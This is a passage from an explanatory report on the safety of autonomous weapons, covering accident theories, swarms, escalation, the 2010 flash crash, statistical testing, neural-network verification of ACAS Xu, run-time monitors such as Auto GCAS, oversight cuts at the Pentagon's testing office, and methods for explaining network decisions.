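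The claim that accidents are inevitable is also limited because it doesn't establish how soon they will happen. As with the Patriot's false missile labels, even a one-in-a-million error becomes likely after enough opportunities, but an army might take a year or a century to fly that many missions. Scharre accepts that nobody can reliably calculate such a system's accident rate in advance. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying risky designs, which have hidden interactions and little slack, than for predicting how often they will fail.

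### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They concluded that good design and management can make even very hazardous operations extremely safe. People in these organisations constantly consider what could go wrong, train continually and let whoever notices a problem act on it.

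The political scientist Scott Sagan set the two schools side by side in a comparison that appears in UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). These are some of the main disagreements:

| Question | High-reliability view | Normal-accident view |
|---|---|---|
| Is safety the main goal? | Yes | It competes with other goals |
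| Do backups help? | Yes, they make reliable systems from unreliable parts | They often cause accidents by adding hidden interactions |
| Does training help? | Yes, if it is continuous | Not for events that nobody has imagined |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error | Denial and faulty reports get in the way |

The disagreement over backups depends largely on whether they fail independently. If each of two sensors fails on one mission in 100, both would fail on one mission in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if jamming disables both on one mission in 1,000, the weapon loses both sensors about once in 900 missions. The second sensor still helps, but by much less than the designers calculated. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators.

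The US military has broadly taken the optimistic side. An article from NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher, relies on safety reviews and reliable engineering to manage the risks of autonomous weapons, as for any other weapon. The record of aircraft carriers suggests that armed forces can run complicated systems safely. But that record depends on having trained people present when something goes wrong, and an autonomous weapon may be far from anyone with that training. UNIDIR adds that a commander may prefer radio silence to the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

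### Safety as control of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the assumption, common in reliability engineering, that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. In her view, as set out by McCarthy, whose thesis she supervised, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system in its surroundings and not to any single part. Accidents happen when nothing enforces a necessary limit on how the parts behave together. In the two-mode autopilot, both modes are perfectly reliable, but nothing enforces a minimum time between switches.

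Leveson's method treats software, operators, commanders and procurement offices as controllers in a hierarchy. Each one needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of what it controls. Analysts look for commands that a controller failed to give, gave at the wrong time, stopped too soon or should never have given. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 incident, the officer at the command post had a reasonable goal and a working way to act, but had a wrong model of what the battery would do, which replacing a faulty component would not have corrected.

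This view is less fatalistic than Perrow's. Leveson holds that systems drift towards higher risk in ways people can predict and detect, for example as crews get used to a missing data link. Her view also discourages investigators from stopping once they have found an operator to blame. However, McCarthy applied the method to an accident whose outcome was already known. Before an accident, analysts have to think of the dangerous interaction themselves, and they could overlook a date line just as testers did. A trained policy is harder still to analyse, because engineers cannot tell from its weights what model of the situation it has, if any.

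### Swarms

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another instead of each following separate orders. Its members often use local rules, which depend only on what nearby machines are doing. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocks on a computer without describing a flock in the program. He gave each simulated bird three local rules: keep clear of its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them.

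Simulations show that the behaviour of a group can be predictable on average and still change abruptly. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles that repeatedly adopted the average direction of their neighbours, plus a random error. The particles moved in all directions when the errors were large, but once the errors fell below a critical level, most of the group moved the same way. A researcher could predict that the group would align, but not which direction it would take. Similarly, an operator might know roughly how well a swarm of armed drones covers an area without knowing which drone will attack which vehicle.

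The number of drones in a group can matter as much as the rules they follow. In a line of drones, for example, each might be programmed to stay 10 metres behind the one in front, with a spacing error 5 per cent larger than that of the drone ahead. An error of 1 metre at the front grows to 1.05¹⁰ = 1.6 metres ten drones later, which would probably look harmless in a trial with a short line. After fifty drones the error is 11.5 metres, more than the gap itself, and drones collide even though each has followed its rule correctly.

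Larger groups do not always perform worse. In the air combat simulations by Selmonaj and colleagues, a commander trained with three aircraft on each side did nearly as well with ten. Those aircraft shared one simulator and one training scheme, unlike MonoRace and the rival drone it flew into. Members of a military swarm would normally share their positions, so they should avoid such collisions as long as their radio links work.

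PAX, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, lists cooperation between weapons among the trends that make it harder for users to understand what might trigger an attack. The line of drones supports this concern, since a user who fully understood one drone could still wrongly predict how fifty would behave together.

### Opponents with secret designs

Designers of a swarm can simulate all its members, but when two hostile systems meet, each side's designers know only their own system. Scharre points out that rivals have good reason to hide how their systems behave, because an enemy can exploit behaviour that it can predict. Adversarial policies exploited the Go program KataGo in this way.

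Whether an exchange of fire escalates can depend on how both sides' systems are programmed, as a simple model shows. Two countries send armed robot boats to patrol a disputed strait, and both program them to return fire. Country A's boats fire an average of 1.2 shots for every shot they receive, and country B's fire 0.9. A faulty sensor then causes A's boats to fire ten shots. B's boats reply with 9 and A's with 10.8, so each round is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as large as the last. After 30 rounds, which take one minute at two seconds each, A's boats are firing about 100 shots at a time.

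If B's number had been 0.8, the product would have been 0.96 and the exchange would have died down. Whether the exchange grows depends on the product, which neither country can calculate without the other's secret number. Each could truthfully tell its government that its boats had passed every test. The designers could simulate many possible opponents, but the real one might follow a rule they had not considered.

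A person can sometimes stop such an exchange by asking whether the enemy's apparent behaviour makes sense. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled the launch of five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would be much larger and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had minutes to decide, but the boats in the example would have fired dozens of shots before an officer had read the first alert.

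### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide the best-documented case of algorithms from competing owners interacting faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (Chilton, 2010). The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It completed the sale in 20 minutes, when a sale of that kind would normally have taken several hours.

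The rule was based on the assumption that a busy market has plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the price of the futures fell by about 3 per cent. Then, in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 per cent rule, those trades alone called for the sale of another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as the traders had added.

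The fall spread from futures to shares. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points and that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the day's transactions with those of the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that their programs were working normally, but in a market where their usual behaviour had become harmful.

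Even so, the cause remains in dispute. Regulators had records of every trade. Their joint findings appeared on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior CFTC official held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. Scharre notes that independent research points to several causes acting together. Investigators of a clash between two secret weapon systems would probably not have either side's records.

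The comparison with war fails in several ways, some of which make war look worse. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* records that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also worked with the exchanges on circuit breakers that pause trading in a share if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes, whereas two countries at war have no regulator that can impose a pause on both.

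Other differences make a "flash war" less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs all respond to the same prices within milliseconds, whereas a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second needs 30 seconds to travel 30 kilometres. Weapons also run out of ammunition, and most are too far apart to affect each other. The crash shows that programs can amplify one another's actions while working normally, but it is not a basis for estimating how often weapons would do so.

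Scharre concludes that militaries will have to build in their own safeguards. Country A could program its boats to stop firing after 50 shots until an officer approves more. They would reach that limit within about ten seconds. If B's boats only returned fire, the exchange would end there, whatever B's secret number was. But if B learned of the limit, it could send decoys to draw the 50 shots, then attack before an officer approved more.

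## Testing, mathematical proof and run-time limits

Testing is the usual way to find out whether a weapon works, but it is poorly suited to showing that a dangerous failure is rare. Engineers can supplement it with mathematical proof, which covers every input in a stated range, and with run-time limits, such as a rule that makes robot boats stop after 50 shots. Proof covers only properties somebody has thought to write down, and limits work only on quantities the weapon can measure.

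### How many clean trials are enough

If a weapon has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−n × p) when p is small. This chance falls to about 5 per cent when n × p reaches 3. A team that sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. After 3,000 such trials, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure, or 411 years at 20 trials a day. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. The one-in-a-million standard is reasonable, because Patriot software with that error rate could still have mistaken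 two or three friendly aircraft for missiles during the 2003 war in Iraq.

The rule also assumes that the trials fairly sample the conditions the weapon will meet. Few test ranges can provide such a sample, because an enemy chooses some of those conditions and will look for ones the testers left out.

### Simulated trials

A simulator that runs a thousand trials per second completes three million in 50 minutes, but the result limits only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose one real mission in 10,000 involves a fault that the simulator leaves out, like the loose camera cable on the MonoRace drone, and this fault always makes the weapon fail. The true failure rate is then at least 100 times the limit calculated from the simulated trials, and running more of these trials will not reveal the fault.

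Militaries need simulation to test weapons. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major US weapons. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, so testers must keep checking their simulators against physical tests. These checks also cover only a sample of scenarios. If a simulator correctly predicts the outcome of all 300 live trials, it could still be wrong in up to 1 per cent of cases, and the weapon's rare failures may be among them.

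### Why retraining restarts the count

A network with new weights is a different function, so a failure-free record with the old weights puts no upper limit on its failure rate. Developers can change weights quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team flying the X-62A fighter learned to adapt its AI programs and load them from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after takeoff.

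Some of the earlier evidence remains valid for the new version, including tests of the airframe, engine and sensors. The team can also rerun stored trials on it. This is regression testing, which the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for after changes. It shows whether the new version has lost an ability the old one had, but it is less good at revealing new kinds of failure, because the stored trials come from known problems.

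Repeated retraining can also make a test too easy to pass. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 trials, and passing the test requires 3,000 trials without a failure. The network has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers submit 50 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The usual remedy is a final set of trials that the developers have never seen and the testers use only once.

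### Searching for failures

Most random trials test easy cases. A search uses the result of each trial to choose the next one. It needs a score for how close a trial came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a missile and a friendly aircraft.

Suppose a weapon fails only when wind speed and target speed each fall within a narrow band covering 1 per cent of their range. On average, one random trial in 10,000 falls in both bands. If the weapon's test score worsens steadily towards the bands, a search can repeatedly halve the range it has to examine. Seven halvings narrow a range 128-fold, so a few dozen trials may be enough for both variables. If the score does not worsen until the weapon fails, the search is no better than random trials.

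An attack program can use the slopes of a neural network's loss, as training does, but it changes the input instead of the weights. It tries to raise the loss while keeping every pixel within a small distance of its original value. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems whose makers ran such an attack for 100 steps from 1,000 starting points to remove the images on which the network was easy to fool.

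A failure found in this way is definite evidence, because anyone can rerun the same input, but it does not show how often the failure will occur in use. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the 3/n rule applies only to random trials. Ladner and colleagues also include problems containing deliberately hidden failures that are hard to find with standard attacks.

### ACAS Xu and the 2017 proofs

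Engineers need a proof to establish that no failure exists within some range of inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its narrow task and clear inputs make it a good subject for proof, although it is not a weapon.

Developers first designed ACAS Xu as a table of the best advice for each situation, but the table took up more than two gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked a prototype of these networks.

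Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

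A provable property links a range of inputs to a condition on the outputs, for example "if the other aircraft is directly ahead and within these distances, 'clear of conflict' never has the lowest score". The range contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all. Katz and colleagues note that developers had earlier run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but consider this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the networks.

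A proof is possible because the networks consist of simple pieces. Each node computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative. Engineers call this function a ReLU and write it max(0, z). Consider a toy network with one input x and two nodes:

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2 when x is between 0 and 3. The first node is at most 2 and the second at most 1, but adding these limits shows only that y is at most 3. The engineer then splits the problem at x = 1. When x is at least 1, the second node is zero and y = x − 1, which is at most 2. When x is below 1, the first node is zero and y = 1 − x, which is at most 1. These cases cover every input between 0 and 3, so the property holds.

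A network with 300 nodes could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of them. It looks for an input that breaks the property, beginning with trial values that may be inconsistent with some of the nodes, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a node into its two cases only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property holds. These are some of the results:

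| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
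| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for the 1 network checked |

Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours of computing. Checking the last one revealed an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Any retrained network would need new proofs as well as new tests, but a computer can repeat the proofs using the same properties.

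These proofs also assume that rounding errors did not affect the results. Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers for speed and regularly checked that the errors were small. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee that the answers are right.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Programs that prove such properties are called verifiers, and their makers have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Eleven teams entered in 2026. Verifiers had 116 seconds to check each ACAS Xu property, some of which had originally taken days to check.

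The networks in the 2026 competition varied widely in size. Parameters are the weights and similar adjustable numbers:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million |

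Verifiers may attempt a problem without solving it, and the property being checked matters as much as the size of the network. Most image problems concern local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to an image x and to every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small amount δ. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of a set of small test photographs correctly. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved for 66.0 per cent that the label would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For another 6.6 per cent, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds. The figures were lower for changes of up to 8 steps, which is still far less than fresh snow changes many pixels. A network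 of the same design labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 per cent.

The leading verifiers combine bounds and splits, as in the toy example, but run the calculations on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once and solved 3,164 problems, while the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

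Many control networks are small enough for formal verification tools. The network that flew the MonoRace drone, for example, has fewer nodes than an ACAS Xu network. For weapons controlled by networks this small, deciding which properties to prove may be harder than proving them.

### When the list of properties is incomplete

A verifier checks only the properties that engineers specify. Engineers could prove every property on their list and still field a dangerous weapon because they had omitted one that mattered. The X-62A's developers added limits against overstressing the aircraft only after the early simulations, and proving every earlier rule would not have revealed that these limits were missing.

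A list can also contain properties that people do not want. Thirty-five ACAS Xu networks failed the second property in the table, and the developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The proof attempt was useful because it made people reconsider what they had asked for.

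The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only single pieces of advice, not a whole flight. Katz and colleagues left to later work the question of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other. One group of problems in the 2026 competition addresses such questions by including equations for how the machine moves. The verifier has to prove that a machine in a safe state at the start of a step is still in one at the end, so that a machine that starts safe stays safe indefinitely. These problems have only two to six variables, and the proof holds only if the equations of motion are right. A proof about a dogfight would also require a description of everything the opponent might do.

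Conditions are harder to specify for camera images. An engineer can define "closer than 500 metres" as a range of one ACAS Xu input, but cannot define "a bus full of civilians" as a range of pixel values. Some researchers therefore connect the network they want to check to a second one that generates images. In one example, an aircraft steers along a taxiway, and four numbers control the generated view: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every view the generator can produce. If the generator never produces snow, the proof does not apply to snow, so there is still a simulation gap, now between generated and real images.

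### Run-time monitors and Auto GCAS

Engineers who cannot prove that a complex program is safe can add a run-time monitor, a simpler, separately checked program that overrides the complex one when it is about to cross a set limit. The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets, overrides a human pilot, but the same design can override a trained policy.

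Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a sponsored article, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describe the main elements. In simplified form, the cycle works like this:

1. The navigation system, which includes GPS, supplies the aircraft's position and motion.
2. The computer looks up the ground around the aircraft's present and projected positions in a stored terrain map.
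3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
4. If that path clears the ground by a set margin, the computer does nothing and repeats the cycle.
5. If the path would cut into the margin, the computer takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

The height at which the computer takes over depends on the dive. In an invented example, a jet dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height each second. Rolling upright takes one second. If the jet then pulls up at 4 g, it follows a circle with a radius of 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres and loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the computer has to act at about 287 metres. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it has to act at about 733 metres. The computer waits until the last moment because pilots often fly low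 on purpose and would soon switch off a system that interrupted them.

Air Combat Command reports that testers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system recorded 1,670 pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure before testing ended in 2010. By the 3/n rule, this puts an upper bound of about 0.18 per cent on the failure rate per pull-up in the conditions they tested. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in May 2016 an allied pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during training, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and saved it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

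*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. But a count of saves omits the crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure.

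A monitor also reduces the work involved in retraining. Engineers can change a trained policy every week without changing the monitor, so the evidence about the monitor remains largely valid. But how often the monitor has to act may change. If a risky policy needed a pull-up every ten flying hours, and 0.18 per cent of pull-ups failed, there would be a crash about every 5,600 hours. Switching control from the policy to the monitor can also cause instability.

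### Why "do not attack a civilian" is harder to monitor

Auto GCAS works because its limit is easy to check and enforce. Instruments and a map can supply the jet's height above the ground, and physics predicts fairly accurately where the jet will be in three seconds. The ground is stationary and cannot evade or deceive the sensors. Pulling up is nearly always safe, and the program that decides when to do it can be much simpler than the pilot or policy it overrides.

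No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, so a monitor would have to infer it from clothing, behaviour and surroundings, usually through a camera. This would require a recogniser at least as complicated as the one that chose the target, and just as hard for engineers to verify. If both recognisers had learned from similar images, they would often make the same mistakes.

The right response is also less clear. Holding fire protects a person whom the weapon has mistaken for a soldier, but if a ship's gun holds fire against a real missile, the crew may die. A monitor that blocks every doubtful attack could make such a gun useless, while one that blocks only the clearest mistakes would let many others through.

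Engineers can still monitor simpler conditions related to civilian harm. A program could cancel an attack if an infrared camera detects any warm, person-sized object within 50 metres of the target. This rule would have been relevant in Zaporizhzhia, where people were sheltering beside the drone's route, though it would not have stopped the drone from hitting a wall. It would also miss people inside a building or vehicle, and an enemy who knew about the rule could protect a tank by standing next to it. Even a program that monitored this condition perfectly would not ensure compliance with the rule against attacking civilians.

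### Limits on area, duration and target type

Users can also reduce the number of situations a weapon encounters. Suppose a munition searches 10 square kilometres of farmland an hour, the land has three tractors per square kilometre, and the munition's recogniser mistakes 4 per cent of tractors for tanks. In an hour the munition passes 30 tractors and makes 1.2 such mistakes on average. If the user restricts it to one square kilometre and six minutes, it passes three tractors and makes 0.12 mistakes on average, although the recogniser's error rate is still 4 per cent.

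A short search also helps because the user's knowledge of the area goes out of date. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle can arrive from 4 kilometres away in six minutes and from 40 kilometres away in an hour. A commander who has just checked a small area can predict with some confidence what will be there for the next few minutes.

These limits are useful even when nobody knows how the weapon will fail. UNIDIR concluded in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in some ways that nobody can anticipate. A boundary contains such a failure if the weapon still measures its position correctly and the software enforces the boundary separately from the recogniser.

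By contrast, the weapon usually relies on its recogniser to apply limits on target type. An instruction to attack only tanks does not protect a tractor that the recogniser labels as a tank. The limit works better when the user also restricts the weapon to a suitable area. For example, a weapon allowed to attack only large warships will meet few objects it could mistake for one if it operates far from shipping routes.

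Enemies can interfere with position limits by jamming GPS. If a drone then estimates its position from its own speed and heading, with an error of 2 per cent of the distance flown, it may be 200 metres out after 10 kilometres, so the software would have to stop it 200 metres inside the boundary. Every limit also makes the weapon less useful to the military, since a target escapes if it leaves the permitted area or arrives a minute too late.

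### Military test organisations

The US Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary independent judgments of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant, to 30.

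Staff numbers have since partly recovered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts for each unit that add up to 45 in January 2026. The office's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but that still leaves nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps. Jamming and false signals are among the conditions most likely to put autonomous weapons in situations their training did not cover. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. These findings concern weapons of every kind and do not show that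 any particular autonomous weapon went untested.

New systems may also reach troops by a faster route that receives less oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on this "middle tier" route, according to GAO figures cited in a letter from two Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. After Hegseth's order, Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties.

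Outsiders now have less access to the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its public annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is plausible, but the reports had been public for years. POGO, a watchdog group, found in mid-August that the files were still on the site but no longer linked.

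The Pentagon has not fully adapted its test policy to software that changes often. In December 2025 GAO called for repeated testing, earlier involvement of testers, continuing feedback from users, and digital twins (detailed simulations updated to match a real system). The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had carried out none of the recommendations by August 2026.

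DOT&E plans to rewrite its test policy and manuals, combine data from developers' tests with data from military use, and build diagnostic tools into software so that teams can find faults earlier. This approach suits networks that developers retrain every few weeks, because testers could keep adding to the evidence for each version after it enters service. To apply the 3/n rule, testers would have to record which version was running in each trial and start a new count whenever the weights changed.

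## Explaining a weapon's decisions, and what law and policy require

Many trials without a failure put an upper limit on how often a weapon is likely to fail, but they do not show why it hit a particular target. Engineers have several methods for finding out why afterward, all of which work better on written rules than on trained networks. Governments disagree about whether the law should require such explanations.

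### Event logs and replay

The most basic method is to record the sensor data the software received and run it again through the exact same program and weights. The replay produces every intermediate number, from the first radar echo to the command for the fins. For the ship's gun, a replay would show whether the track was already wrong when it reached the firing rule.

Logs are most useful when the recorded numbers have a physical meaning. The MonoRace team traced two drone crashes to an overloaded accelerometer because engineers know what a reading of 16 g means. They can't interpret a value of 0.73 at one node of a neural network in the same way.

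A weapon that explodes usually destroys its own log. Ten minutes of uncompressed colour images, at 640 by 640 pixels and 30 images a second, fill about 22 gigabytes. A cheap memory card can hold that much. Sending the images by radio before the explosion would save them, but it would also reveal the weapon's position, and the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

A replay can also differ from the original run. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects rounding. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Real computers keep many more figures, so the difference is tiny, but it could move a score of 60 per cent across a threshold.

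### Heat maps over an image

A heat map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's score for a class such as "tank". Software calculates a number for each pixel or patch and displays it as a colour. One method calculates ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the raw score s changes with pixel xᵢ. Another covers one patch at a time and measures how far the score falls.

The toy tank detector, which relies too heavily on track marks, scores a tank on mud at 88 per cent. Covering the turret lowers the score to 60 per cent, and covering the track marks lowers it to 40. The map would therefore be brightest over the marks, so an engineer could find the fault before anyone used the detector in snow.

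Some heat maps, however, depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. The classifiers could no longer recognise anything, so their heat maps should have changed completely. This happened with some methods, but the maps from a popular one called guided backpropagation looked almost the same, because it mostly traces the edges in a picture. An investigator might take a bright outline around a gun barrel as evidence that the network had responded to the barrel, although a network with random weights would have produced a similar outline.

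Even a reliable map shows only where in an image a network responds, not what it responds to there. If the map for a misclassified harvester is bright over the unloading pipe, a person can guess that the pipe resembled a gun. If the whole vehicle is bright, the map is little help in explaining the error.

### Trees fitted to a network

Engineers can also train a decision tree, which is a set of readable conditions, to imitate a network. They fit the tree to a large set of situations and the network's action in each. The tree's fidelity is the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network.

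Suppose a decision tree matches a combat policy in 9,990 of 10,000 test situations, a fidelity of 99.9 per cent. The other ten are the only situations in which a friendly aircraft is close to the line of fire. The tree holds fire in all ten but the policy shoots, so a reviewer who read only the tree would approve a safeguard that the policy lacks.

Differences between the tree and the policy also accumulate over time. A policy that acts ten times a second makes 600 choices in a minute. If the tree has a 99.9 per cent chance of matching each choice, independently of the others, the two differ at least once in about 45 per cent of one-minute flights. After they first differ, they are in different situations, and the tree may no longer explain what the policy does.

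VIPER, a method from Bastani and colleagues (2018), reduces the first problem by giving more weight to situations in which a wrong choice would have worse consequences. Designers can also install the tree in place of the network, which makes the explanation exact. This is practical when a policy receives a few measurements, but not when it receives the 1.2 million numbers in a camera image. Conversely, a network trained to imitate a readable table can differ from it, as one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks did.

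### Counterfactual questions

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different result. The input is the recorded situation x, and the output is the most similar situation x′ for which the system f gives another answer:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures how different the two situations are. The friendly jet that the invented decision tree classified as an anti-radiation missile was descending at 25 metres per second, with its heading 4 degrees off the battery. The tree would have labelled it differently if it had descended 5 metres per second more slowly or if its heading had been just over 6 degrees further off. To say which change is smaller, someone has to decide how many degrees of heading are equivalent to one metre per second of descent.

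Several counterfactuals can be true at once and point to different remedies. The RAF board concluded that a valid IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, which points to the aircraft's transponder. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might also have saved it, and that remedy lies in the Patriot's software.

In images, the smallest change that switches the label from "tank" to "truck" is usually a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Engineers therefore restrict the search to realistic changes, such as adding snow or moving the vehicle, but this requires a simulator that renders them accurately. The search can also be unstable. Using models for tasks such as credit decisions, Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that slightly changing the starting case can produce a very different counterfactual.

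### Explaining trained policies

A policy is harder to explain than a single classification because each action affects the later ones. Some work from 2025 and 2026 trains part of the policy to be readable instead of analysing it afterwards. SkyDreamer, the drone-racing system of 2025, was trained so that a separate part of the network could convert its internal memory into quantities such as the drone's position and speed. After a crash, engineers can compare that position with the true one. A large difference suggests that a bad estimate caused the crash; otherwise, a bad manoeuvre probably did. The conversion shows that the memory contains the position, but not that the steering commands depend on it.

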